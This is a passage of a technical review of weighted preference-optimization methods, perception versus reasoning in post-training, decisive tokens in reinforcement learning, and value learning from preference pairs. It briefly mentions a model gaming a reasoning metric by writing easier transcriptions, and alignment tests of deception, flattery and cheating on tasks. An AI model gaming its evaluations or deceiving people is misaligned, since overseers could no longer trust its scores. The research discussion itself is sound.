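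Three more training runs would help separate these explanations: one that swaps the two segments' weights, one that uses the same weights for every pair, and one that uses plain DPO with a retuned β. Shen and colleagues don't report any of them.

*GAW-PO* includes controls of this kind, although it weights tokens rather than segments. A token in a rejected response gets a small weight if its gradient aligns with that of the preferred response or with the average gradient of all preferred responses in the dataset. The formula keeps these weights between 0.27 and 0.73, while tokens in preferred responses keep a weight of 1. The weights come from the model's own gradients, so no judge supplies extra information.

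The weights are below 1, so they weaken the push against rejected responses as a whole. To measure this effect separately, the researchers trained one model with every rejected token weighted at 0.489, the average of their weights, and another with random weights between 0 and 1. All three models started from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and used a very small β of 0.002. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

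| Test | Gradient-based weights | Same weight everywhere | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 75.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 67.8 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 70.0 | 68.0 | 67.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.6 |
| Average of all 11 benchmarks | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |

Plain DPO lost almost all of its performance at this β. Roughly halving the push against rejected text prevented the collapse, no matter which tokens the reduction applied to. So most of the benefit over plain DPO in this setting came from reducing the total strength of that push. The control with equal weights is in effect an extreme version of DPO-Shift.

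Choosing the right tokens added another 2.1 points on average. About four-fifths of this came from the three programming benchmarks, and the mathematics results hardly depended on the choice of tokens. Rejected programs often contain a lot of correct code, which may be why the choice of tokens to penalize matters more in programming. But the largest difference, on HumanEval+, may not be robust. A variant that compared tokens with two average gradients instead of one scored 63.0% on that benchmark, close to the control with equal weights, while variants with four or eight scored over 75%.

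The controls also cast doubt on the smaller gain of 0.97 points over standard DPO at the usual β of 0.1. In that comparison, *GAW-PO* trained its own model with five times the learning rate used for standard DPO. When both methods used the higher rate, they performed similarly at large values of β, so the learning rate may explain some or all of the gain.

In some of the paper's examples, the weights are higher on errors. One rejected answer calls an acidic oxide "strongly basic" and then, in brackets, describes it as acidic. The word "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high one where it is wrong. Weights also tend to be higher at the start of an error than on the tokens that complete it. This suggests that the useful boundary between high and low weights can lie inside a segment. Raising the weight of the reasoning as a whole would increase the penalty on its correct steps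 as well as on the mistake.

### Other sources for the weights

Weights can counteract uneven learning or reinforce it, depending on where they come from. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) estimates the importance of each token by comparing two models, one trained with ordinary DPO and the other with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. In a preferred response, a token gets a high weight, up to 4.5, if it is much more likely under the first model than under the second. In a rejected response, the highest weights go to tokens that are more likely under the second model.

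If ordinary DPO has learned polite openings better than reasoning, the two models will differ most on the openings, and the method will give the openings more weight. The method amplifies whatever DPO has already learned, which helps if DPO has learned the right tokens. It seems to have done so for safety. On one safety dataset, Llama-2-7B gave safe responses to 96.7% of test prompts with the estimated weights, compared with 74.9% when every token had a weight of 1. In an example from the same dataset, the highest weights in the preferred response fell on words related to safety.

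With random weights, only 21% of the responses were safe, but that control is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues drew the weights from the range −0.5 to 1.5. If they drew them uniformly, a quarter of the weights were negative, and training pushed those tokens in the wrong direction. The control with equal weights is also hard to interpret, because its weights may not have the same average as the estimated ones.

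The method also depends on how well the two models distinguish tokens. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with a single model, instructed to be harmless in one case and harmful in the other, only 75.9% of responses were safe. On the 11 benchmarks in *GAW-PO*, mostly on mathematics, programming and reasoning, token weights from two DPO models raised the average score from 41.0 to 41.3. Two other methods of weighting tokens scored slightly below standard DPO.

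*ASPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) works with sentences, which are between tokens and large segments in size. It calculates a reward for each sentence from the model's own predictions, without another model or a judge, and reports better overall performance for models that work with images and text. *Se-DPO*, by contrast, learns its token weights during training. Neither method uses anything outside the model to check whether a highly weighted passage contains good reasoning.

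An external judge can supply that check, as in fDPO. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, score every sentence on several aspects of quality and find that this works better than a single score for the whole response. In a later paper, Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, describe the method in detail. The judge gives each sentence 0 to 4 points for completeness, clarity, correctness, safety and helpfulness, and a weighted average of these becomes the sentence's score, s. The method then matches the best sentences of the preferred response with the worst ones of the rejected response and adds up one loss for each match:

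Loss for one match = −log σ(β × [s⁺ × LR⁺ − s⁻ × LR⁻])

LR⁺ and LR⁻ are the log-ratios of the two sentences in a match. Each match has its own sigmoid σ, so learning one sentence doesn't reduce the training signal for the next.

When Shashidhar and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model this way, its win rate was 43.3%, compared with 58.9% for plain DPO. Their formula, as written, may be part of the reason. It gives a rejected sentence with a score of 0 a weight of 0, so training does nothing to discourage the worst sentences and pushes hardest against the better ones. The win rate fell to 37.2% when they added noise to the sentence scores used in the evaluation. But they had trained that model on the original scores, so this doesn't show how well the training tolerates a judge's mistakes.

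Kachroo and colleagues set the weights by hand. Their loss is a weighted sum of four DPO losses, one each for the restatement of the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the whole response. The weights stand outside σ, so they change how strongly training affects a segment without changing how large a margin is enough. Separate losses also prevent starvation. In the 24-and-6 example, separate losses with equal weights would give margins of about 28 and 14 after as many steps as plain DPO needs. This helps the reasoning more than fDPO can, since fDPO's limit is 9.5. However, separate losses require every segment of the preferred response to be better than its counterpart. If a response won for its reasoning despite a poor description, the separate loss for the description would teach the model to describe badly.

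In one experiment, Kachroo and colleagues trained each model in three stages with different weights. The table shows the change in average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percentage points relative to the model before preference training.

| Training | Weight on reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, mostly restatement | 0.15 | −0.1 | +1.8 |
| Stage 2, mostly reasoning | 0.50 | +3.7 | −0.9 |
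| Stage 3, mixed | 0.30 | +4.2 | −1.3 |
| Plain DPO | None | −0.3 | −1.1 |

Qwen improved most in the stage that emphasized reasoning, while Llama got worse in the same stage. Much of Llama's decline comes from one small competition test, but its accuracy on the other four benchmarks also fell between the first stage and the last. The comparison with plain DPO is also confounded, because the weighted models trained on GPT-4.1's rewritten answers while the DPO models trained on the original forum answers, so Qwen's gains may come from the clearer text rather than the weights.

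### Pairs that differ only in the reasoning

Developers can also change the pairs instead of the loss. If both responses contain the same description, word for word, its contribution to the margin cancels, and the whole margin has to come from the reasoning. Developers then don't need to choose weights or measure how easy each segment is to learn. If they find that the model is learning style or descriptions at the expense of reasoning, they could add such pairs to their data, just as they might reweight the losses in SFT.

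Shen and colleagues' training data already included 100,000 pairs of a related kind, alongside 400,000 ordinary ones. To make each pair, they took a good response and changed only the value in its conclusion, leaving the description and reasoning the same. In one example, the preferred response gives a distance of 11 metres and the rejected one gives 10. fDPO's weights cannot shift learning between segments in such a pair, because the description's margin is zero whatever its β.

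These pairs usefully teach the model to state the result that its reasoning supports, but they don't teach it to reason. The reasoning is the same in both responses, so its margin is also zero. The distinction can be finer than the benchmark requires. For example, if the true distance is 11 metres, an answer of 10 metres counts as correct.

Training the reasoning itself requires responses that diverge at a reasoning step. *GAW-PO* describes an earlier method, Step-DPO, that finds the first wrong step in a solution and compares a correct and an incorrect continuation from that point. The correct steps before that point are the same in both responses, so training doesn't penalize them. However, someone has to locate the error, by hand or with a strong model, and generate new continuations.

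Closely matched pairs also bring back the problems of similar responses. The model learns more slowly, and displacement lowers the probability of the text the responses share after their first difference. Ending both responses soon after the step in question should reduce displacement, since it leaves little shared text after that difference.

In practice, it is hard to build preference pairs that differ only in their reasoning. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to create pairs in which the training signal came from the reasoning rather than the final answer. They were training two models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, to reason in Cantonese. SFT had damaged both. The smaller model skipped its reasoning in 64.5% of responses because a quarter of its SFT examples had none. The larger one often got stuck in loops and failed to finish.

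The researchers generated four responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, using the model they were going to train. For the smaller model, the response to the plain instruction won 54.2% of the AI judge's comparisons, and the response to the instruction asking for a very detailed answer won 19.9%. The researchers had expected the detailed instruction to produce better answers. Labelling the pairs by instruction alone would have made many of the labels wrong, so they ranked the responses by a combined score for quality, the language of the reasoning and length. This left about 12,000 pairs for the smaller model and 15,000 for the larger.

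The table shows how DPO on these pairs changed the models' average scores on benchmarks about Hong Kong, Cantonese and general knowledge.

| Model | Before SFT | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 69.5 | 49.0 | 59.2 |
| 30 billion parameters | 74.4 | 61.9 | 64.2 |

The smaller model recovered half of what it had lost and improved in every category. Its reasoning on eight test prompts grew from a total of 211 tokens to 2,652. The larger model gained 15.9 points on MMLU, the general knowledge test, but little or nothing elsewhere. The share of its responses that hit the length limit fell from 24.9% to 12.5%. In both models, DPO mainly repaired the form of the reasoning, by making them write it out or finish it. Cheng and colleagues concluded that preference pairs alone could not restore the ability to solve hard problems, and went on to use reinforcement learning.

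The pairs also unintentionally taught the models to write longer final answers. Cheng and colleagues had required the preferred response to have a longer final answer than the rejected one, so length alone was enough to rank every pair correctly. The benchmark, however, asks for only the letter of the correct option. The share of answers that consisted of a single letter was 99% before SFT, 70% after SFT and 10% after DPO. On questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89.3 to 77.4 because 29 of its 84 responses didn't begin with a letter, which the scoring program required. The scores may therefore understate the models' improvement in reasoning.

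## Cases where reasoning improves more than description

Shen and colleagues give the reasoning more weight because they expect training to favour descriptions. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite imbalance in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, where they trained models to solve puzzles from pictures. The models' reasoning improved far more than their reading of the pictures, and giving the reading more weight helped them solve more puzzles.

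### Reading a puzzle and solving it

The puzzles were Sudoku and graph colouring. In graph colouring, the solver colours the dots of a diagram with as few colours as possible, so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. The models first transcribed each picture as a grid of digits or a list of the diagram's lines, then reasoned towards a solution. Wu and colleagues call the first part perception. It is a strict form of description, because each picture has only one correct transcription.

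Programs generated the puzzles, so the researchers knew every correct transcription and could measure three things:

- Perception accuracy is the share of responses with a completely correct transcription.
- Reasoning accuracy is the share of puzzles the model solves when it receives the correct transcription and only has to reason from it.
- End-to-end accuracy is the share of puzzles the model solves when it has to do both parts itself.

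Wu and colleagues could have measured reasoning more simply by checking each solution against the model's own transcription. They decided against this because a model could then score better by writing transcriptions that are easier to reason from.

Before training, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, with 2 billion parameters each, could do almost none of the Sudoku or graph colouring tasks. SFT on 2,000 Sudoku examples raised reasoning accuracy by 43.6 percentage points for Qwen and 44.8 for InternVL, but perception accuracy by only 9.8 and 0.2 points. Graph colouring showed the same pattern.

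The perception measure may understate progress. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, so a model that reads each cell correctly 97% of the time would transcribe only about 8% of grids without a mistake, assuming independent errors. But the errors still matter, since one wrong digit can make a Sudoku unsolvable.

### Short segments in supervised fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues attribute the imbalance in SFT to the difference in length between segments. The usual SFT loss averages over tokens, so a short segment has little influence on it. The transcriptions made up 2.2% of the tokens in the graph-colouring examples and 2.5% in the Sudoku examples, and the rest was reasoning from a larger model. For Qwen on graph colouring, perception contributed 1.3% of the loss and 8.5% of the gradient norm.

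To test this explanation, they averaged the loss over each segment separately and weighted the two averages:

Loss = λ × (average loss per perception token) + (1 − λ) × (average loss per reasoning token)

Ordinary SFT corresponds to a λ of about 0.02. With λ at 0.2, one of the values tested, each perception token counts about 11 times as much as a reasoning token. The experiments also included NGDiff, an existing method that keeps adjusting the weights so that the two weighted gradients have the same length. The table shows end-to-end accuracy in percent.

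| Training | Graph colouring, Qwen | Graph colouring, InternVL | Sudoku, Qwen | Sudoku, InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 9.8 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Best fixed λ | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.4 | 14.6 |
| NGDiff | 25.0 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 19.0 |

The largest gain was 18.2 points, for InternVL on Sudoku. A higher λ improved perception but made the models learn reasoning more slowly, and moderate values gave the best end-to-end results. This trade-off remained when the researchers first trained the models on perception alone.

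The gains show that perception had been getting too little training for these tasks, but they don't show that length was the only reason. A segment may also need more training because it is difficult. In Sudoku, perception made up the same share of the tokens for both models, yet it improved much more for Qwen than for InternVL.

NGDiff helped less on ordinary visual questions. It raised Qwen's accuracy by 3.3 points on one benchmark and 1.3 on another, and made no difference on a third.

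### What the outcome reward measures

The researchers next trained the models with GRPO, which rewarded a response for solving the puzzle and gave every token in it the same credit. Reasoning again improved more than perception, but this time giving the perception tokens more weight made the results worse. For Qwen on graph colouring, perception accuracy was 22.6% after ordinary GRPO, 15.4% with λ at 0.1 and 2.2% with λ at 0.5. End-to-end accuracy also fell, from 18.8% after ordinary GRPO to 13.2% with λ at 0.5.

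In samples of 2,500 responses, Wu and colleagues found that the reward had a correlation of 0.34 to 0.43 with correct perception and 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning. A good transcription often went unrewarded because the reasoning after it failed, so the reward was a poor indicator of which transcriptions were good. Putting extra weight on the perception tokens amplifies this noisy signal without making it more accurate.

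However, the same argument applies to reasoning, since a bad transcription can make good reasoning fail. If the reward requires both parts to be correct, and each independently succeeds 30% of the time, then each has the same correlation with the reward, 0.48. Something else must explain the difference, and the scoring probably contributes. A colouring can be valid even if the transcription missed a line, which weakens the link between perception and reward. For this calculation, the researchers also had to judge the reasoning against the model's own transcription. A misread Sudoku may have no solution, so reasoning that succeeds by this standard will usually follow a correct transcription.

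Adding a reward for correct perception improved end-to-end accuracy in three of the four cases, by 2.0, 3.6 and 6.0 points, and lowered it by 1.6 points in the fourth. The largest gain was for Qwen on Sudoku, from 50.6% to 56.6%, but five runs with a perception reward averaged 54.7%, which suggests a typical gain nearer 4 points. Developers rarely have correct transcriptions for real pictures, so the researchers also tried using a stronger model's transcriptions as the standard. For Qwen on graph colouring, this raised accuracy by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points with correct transcriptions.

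### Opposite findings about descriptions

Wu and colleagues used SFT and reinforcement learning rather than DPO, so their results don't refute the claim that DPO over-trains descriptions. SFT has no shared margin that one part of a response could satisfy for another, and their reinforcement learning didn't use fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The descriptions also differ, since Shen and colleagues' are ordinary prose about a scene, which an AI judge can give partial credit, while a Sudoku transcription is either right or wrong.

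But the results are evidence against a general rule that training favours descriptions over reasoning, and against one of the reasons for that rule. Shen and colleagues treat the length of reasoning segments as a source of difficulty, but in the SFT experiments the reasoning had most of the influence on the loss because of its length.

A response with a short, hard description followed by long, routine reasoning would help distinguish between the explanations. For example, a model might have to read a blurred bill and then add up 40 prices.

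| Explanation | Part that improves more | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Easy segments satisfy a shared loss first | Reasoning | The additions are easier than the reading |
| Long segments dominate an average over tokens | Reasoning | It has most of the tokens |
| The reward follows whichever part decides success | Description | The additions nearly always succeed, so the reward depends on the reading |

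The last prediction follows from the same calculation. If the model reads 20% of the bills correctly and adds correctly 95% of the time, the reward has a correlation of 0.97 with correct reading and 0.11 with correct reasoning. Reinforcement learning should then mainly improve the description, the reverse of what happened with the puzzles.

The first two predictions are less certain. If the model already predicts the routine additions with confidence, they contribute little to the SFT loss or the DPO margin despite their length. Most of the DPO margin would then have to come from the description.

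### Preference pairs with and without written reasoning

If easy text crowds out harder text in DPO, a long explanation placed before a short, exact answer might be harmful. In a relevant set of experiments, Liu and colleagues trained ten models, with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, to turn questions into database queries. Each model went through SFT and then DPO on pairs of its own responses, in which one query returned the right result and the other didn't.

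The original dataset contained only queries as answers. For a second version, GPT-4o-mini received each question with its correct query and wrote out the steps from question to query. The table gives the ten models' average accuracy on the test questions, in percent, calculated from the published figures.

| Training data | After SFT | After DPO | Models that improved with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
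| Queries only | 58.8 | 58.6 | 4 of 10 |
| Reasoning and queries | 59.0 | 61.5 | 10 of 10 |

Written reasoning made almost no difference to average accuracy after SFT. It helped after DPO, which raised accuracy by 0.8 to 4.5 points. These figures are for the models' most likely responses. When the researchers sampled responses at random instead, DPO without written reasoning also helped slightly.

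Adjusting β, adding a supervised term to the loss and replacing DPO with a related method all failed to make up for the missing reasoning, with gains below 1.5 points. Reasoning written by a model with only 1.5 billion parameters also made DPO effective, so it didn't have to come from a strong model.

The errors that DPO corrected suggest that it improved more than presentation. Some questions require a query to connect two database tables through a third. DPO corrected 18 of 56 errors in joining tables with written reasoning, and 12 of 77 without it.

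One likely reason is that the reasoning gives DPO more differences to learn from. A query that joins the wrong tables may differ from the correct one in only a few names, while the reasoning before it shows where the plan went wrong. Liu and colleagues didn't measure the margins of the reasoning and the query separately, so this remains a guess. Still, DPO worked better on this task, which requires exact output, when the responses were longer and included more ordinary prose.

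### A few decisive tokens

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers affects the parts of a response very unevenly. *Sparse but Critical*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, found almost no change at most token positions, then tested whether the few positions that did change were responsible for the improvement.

One experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B, which solved about 8% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, with a version trained with GRPO, which solved about 25%. The original model wrote the responses, but the trained model chose the next token wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. Changing an average of 38 tokens per response, or 3.9%, was enough to reach 25%. When the original model instead chose the tokens at such positions in the trained model's responses, 29 changed tokens brought accuracy back to about 8%. A version trained with DAPO solved 44% of the problems,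 and matching it took 280 changed tokens, still only 7.8% of the response.

This is strong evidence that learning is uneven, but not that the rest of the response is under-trained. In the first experiment, the original model wrote the other 96% of the tokens, and they were good enough once the trained model had made a few choices. Training usually didn't have to introduce new words either. At the positions that changed most, the trained model's most likely token was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time.

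The pattern also depends on the training method. SFT on the same original model changed its predictions at many more positions, so DPO may not produce the same few decisive tokens.

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to a reasoning model with 8 billion. About 8% of tokens accounted for most of the disagreement between the two models. The strongest disagreements clustered early in the response, and words related to planning were about seven times as common there as in the whole text.

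They too let the stronger model choose single tokens at points of strong disagreement. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Tokens chosen by the stronger model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 13.0% |
| About 4%, where the models disagreed most | 29.1% |
| 25%, at random | 26.4% |
| The first 25% | 25.7% |
| About 13%, where the models disagreed most | 52.4% |

Replacing the whole first quarter of the response helped less than replacing a few well-chosen tokens. This bears on the earlier findings about opening words because it distinguishes how important a decision is from where it occurs in the response. However, the two models differ in size as well as training, so the experiment shows where a weak model needs help rather than what preference training or reinforcement learning changes.

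### Discourse markers that steer reasoning

Many of these decisive tokens look stylistic. In one example from Shen, Sheng and colleagues, the stronger model contributed words such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which led the smaller model to recheck an ambiguous sentence about football scores. In *Sparse but Critical*, the original model's tokens often seemed as good to a human reader as the tokens they replaced, yet led the reasoning astray. A researcher who classified "Wait" or "But" as style would conclude that reinforcement learning had mainly changed style, even though those changes determined whether the answers were right.

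A large change in the probability of a discourse marker doesn't always mean that the word matters to the answer. In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) took a model's solutions to mathematics problems and recalculated the probability of each token after adding either extravagant praise or condemnation of the solution to the prompt. The largest changes fell on words such as "Wait", "But", "So" and "Therefore", while digits and operators barely moved. Among tokens that changed noticeably under both verdicts, more than 90% moved in the same direction, so the changes revealed little about whether a token had contributed to a correct answer. These changes came from the prompt and not from training, but they show that the probabilities of discourse markers shift easily under many kinds of influence.

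He and colleagues then used these changes to adjust GRPO. When they reduced the credit for the most sensitive tokens by up to 20%, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose to 53.7%, from 49.0% with ordinary GRPO. When the maximum reduction was 50% or more, training collapsed. So the model seems to have been learning too much from these tokens, which fits the idea that easy tokens get too much training, but it still needed them to reason.

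Correct and incorrect solutions also differ in their discourse markers. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how likely reasoning models were to begin a new paragraph with particular words. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average probability of "Wait" was 15.4% in correct solutions and 25.8% in incorrect ones, while that of "Therefore" was 4.1% in correct solutions and 1.6% in incorrect ones. "Wait" is a more natural word to write after something has gone wrong, so its higher probability in incorrect solutions doesn't mean that it causes errors.

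They also studied a model that had learned to reason by SFT on only about 1,000 examples. It used similar words, but its use of "Wait" was less closely tied to the moments when the correct answer suddenly became more likely. This result fits the claim about easy segments better, because a model can pick up the habit of writing "Wait" from a small dataset more easily than it can learn when rechecking is useful.

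### Easy problems in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also favour easy problems over hard ones. Because GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for the same problem, a problem contributes nothing to the update if every response fails. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calculates that, for a problem with a 10% success rate, all eight attempts fail 43% of the time.

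By the same calculation, all eight attempts succeed 43% of the time on a problem with a 90% success rate, so this alone doesn't favour easy problems. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives a problem with success rate p a weight of

1 / √(p × (1 − p))

The weight is 3.3 at success rates of 10% and 90%, and 2 at 50%. Whether easy problems dominate therefore depends on the mix of problems and on how much the model's success rate can still change.

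Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, measured how much easy and hard problems contributed to the gradient when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, 36.4% of the gradient came from problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time, and 4.7% from problems it solved less than 20% of the time. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with fewer nearly solved problems, the shares were 9.6% and 12.2%. Their alternative to GRPO reduced the share from the easiest GSM8K problems to 10.0%, but accuracy rose only from 73.5% to 75.8%. Much of the training on easy problems was apparently wasted, but it did not greatly harm learning on the other problems.

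Hard problems can also be difficult to learn when the training data has no easy problems to crowd them out. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted mathematics problems by difficulty and trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on each group. Copies trained on easy problems improved at them, while copies trained only on hard ones improved very little. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the models stay too close to what they learned in pretraining.

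The small gains on hard problems were still valuable. With 128 attempts at each problem in OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems, the original model solved 68.8% of them at least once. Training on hard problems raised this to 69.9%, and training on easy problems lowered it to 66.4%. But if training on hard problems continued for long, the model began to lose the ability to solve easy ones.

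Easy and hard problems do compete in some training mixtures. In *POPE* (2026), reinforcement learning on a hard problem and an unrelated easy one improved the easy one while the hard one stalled. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) similarly concludes that large gaps in difficulty delay learning on hard problems, while a gradual range lets progress on easier problems carry over to harder ones. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) instead makes hard problems temporarily easier by supplying the beginning of a solution. A model trained this way kept improving after ordinary GRPO had levelled off.

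In these experiments, the easy material was itself reasoning, and the reward depended on whether the answer was correct, not on judges who prefer polite or well-formatted responses. Learning can therefore be uneven even when style is not rewarded.

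## What this implies for teaching a model values

Value learning means getting a system to acquire the values people intend from evidence such as their preferences. For language models, this evidence is commonly preference pairs. If a model trained with DPO learns some parts of a response faster than others, it might learn how kind or honest people talk without learning how they make decisions.

### Tone, judgement and holding a value

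Suppose a user's father blacked out at the wheel last week. He made the user promise to tell nobody, and he still drives his grandchildren to school. Asked for advice, a chatbot could give either of these replies:

- Warm but badly judged: "I'm so sorry, this must be frightening. Your father's trust in you is precious. I'd keep the promise for now and gently suggest a check-up when he feels ready."
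- Blunt but well judged: "Break the promise. If he blacks out again, he could kill the children. Tell him today to stop driving, and if he refuses, tell their parents before the next school run."

The first reply sounds more caring, but the second takes better care of everyone involved, including the father.

Someone who holds a value acts on it in new situations, even when they lose something by doing so or nobody is watching. Judging by a value means working out what it requires in a particular case, which is hardest when it conflicts with another value. A devoted friend can get this wrong and give terrible advice. Sounding like someone who holds a value takes only the right words, so even a swindler can sound devoted. Researchers can observe a model's tone and its decisions, but they have to infer whether it holds a value from how consistently it acts on that value.

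The worry about preference training can then be put as an argument:

1. Values show chiefly in judgement, when aims conflict.
2. In preference pairs, good and bad judgement are harder to tell apart than differences in tone, caveats or refusal phrases.
3. A model learns what is harder to distinguish later and less.
4. So a model may acquire the manner of a value without the judgement.

### Where values show

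In easy cases, very different values lead to the same choice. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a Llama model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The documents attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability for one copy and to a liking for American things for the other. Both copies then went through SFT on the same chats about cheese, which fitted both values equally well. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, and the second tended to endorse pro-American political positions.

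This supports a weaker version of the first premise. Values show wherever different values would lead to different choices, even if the situation isn't a dilemma. For example, a choice between a bus and a taxi revealed a concern for affordability.

A model's behavior in one hard case is also a poor guide to its behavior in others. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, compared the scores of OpenAI's models on many alignment tests, including tests of deception, flattery and cheating on tasks, and found an average rank correlation between tests of only 0.107. And most conversations involve no dilemma, so a model that is honest in thousands of ordinary answers has much of what people want from honesty.

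### Tone and judgement in preference pairs

A sympathetic opening can be the same in every pair, while the right decision depends on the case. The user should break the promise about the blackout but keep one about a surprise party. Across a dataset, "break the promise" would be preferred in some pairs and rejected in others, like the plus and minus signs in the earlier proofs.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that ordinary preference pairs contain little information about values. They measured whether each response supported, opposed or stayed neutral on a topic such as immigration. In UltraFeedback and Anthropic's dialogue dataset, the preferred and rejected responses mostly took similar stances and differed in length, tone or writing style. The labels may also penalize careful judgement, since weighing two duties can look like the backtracking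 that an AI judge disfavored in mathematics.

But DPO can change what a model says about a contested question if the pairs differ clearly. Bhatia and colleagues also made 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive responses as preferred, DPO raised the probability of a supportive stance on immigration by 0.53. When they reversed the labels, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, which it had rarely expressed before.

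However, these pairs always favoured the same side within a dataset, so the preferred stance recurred as a greeting does. A model can learn to support immigration in every answer without judging individual cases. The experiment shows that DPO can shift expressed values, but not how well it learns a decision that varies with the circumstances.

### A theory of diverse values

The third premise draws on Im and Li's finding that DPO learns more distinguishable behaviours faster. Among their personas, statements about agreeableness lay further apart than those about total utilitarianism, but Buddhism was also easy to distinguish, so manner didn't always rank ahead of belief.

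In the work they first released in 2024 and later titled *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, Im and Li asked how the number of values affects learning. In their model, each value has its own direction in the space of representations. Statements that fit the value form a cluster on one side, and statements that conflict with it form a cluster on the other. With K values and Q examples in each cluster, they prove that after a limited amount of training, the share of new examples that the model ranks wrongly is, with high probability, at most

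2KQ² × e^(−Q^(1/4) / 6)

The proof requires tight clusters and little overlap between the answers for different values. Its limit on the error rate doubles when the number of values doubles, and eventually shrinks as the number of examples grows. The limit describes a trend rather than a realistic error rate, because even for one value this simplified version falls below 100% only with more than five billion examples per cluster.

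A more serious limitation for judgement is that the directions are orthogonal and each statement concerns one value, so no example sets loyalty against safety. The theory explains why a model might learn many values slowly, but it can't represent the choice that the user with the sick father faces.

Later work deals with a different kind of conflict, between people. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* proves that comparisons of two responses can't reveal which types of people are behind the labels, while rankings of three or more can. Suppose each judge labels one pair from three options: keep the promise, talk to the father first, or tell the parents at once. If half the judges rank them in that order and half in the reverse order, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half prefer keeping the promise, then telling the parents, then talking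 to the father, and the other half reverse that. Rankings of all three options would distinguish the two cases, because talking to the father is everyone's second choice in the first case and half the judges' last choice in the second.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) finds that even a little information about who gave each label helps. With feedback from every type of user, training can reach the best model for all of them, but no loss of DPO's general kind does this while using the data efficiently. These results concern whose values a model should learn, so they add a difficulty but don't settle whether models learn tone at the expense of judgement.

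### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment, and *LIMA* used 1,000.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this with SFT on datasets of different sizes. On mathematics and multi-step questions, style and formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. This is good evidence for "later" in the third premise but not for "less", because reasoning kept improving. It also comes from SFT, where learning the format doesn't use up the signal for reasoning.

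*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the superficial part of what an aligned model had learned and added only that to the base model. The resulting model did well on tests of safety and toxicity but fell short on school mathematics and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. In this case, the superficial part was not enough for truthfulness, which is itself a value.

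Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides had been using undefined terms. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T with access to the model's weights θ

Under the hypothesis, many tasks need a long program without the model but only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built short ones from compressed training examples, small sets of extra weights, or prompts. Some programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results. Pretraining made strong performance possible, but reaching it could still take a program of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training greatly reduced that size.

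Under this definition, the hypothesis can be true even if reasoning keeps improving with more data. But a short program isn't necessarily superficial in the everyday sense. At six bytes a word, 151 kilobytes holds about 25,000 words, enough for a good deal of moral instruction as well as a tone of voice. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so it is still unknown how much a model needs to be told to judge well.

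### Manner without judgement

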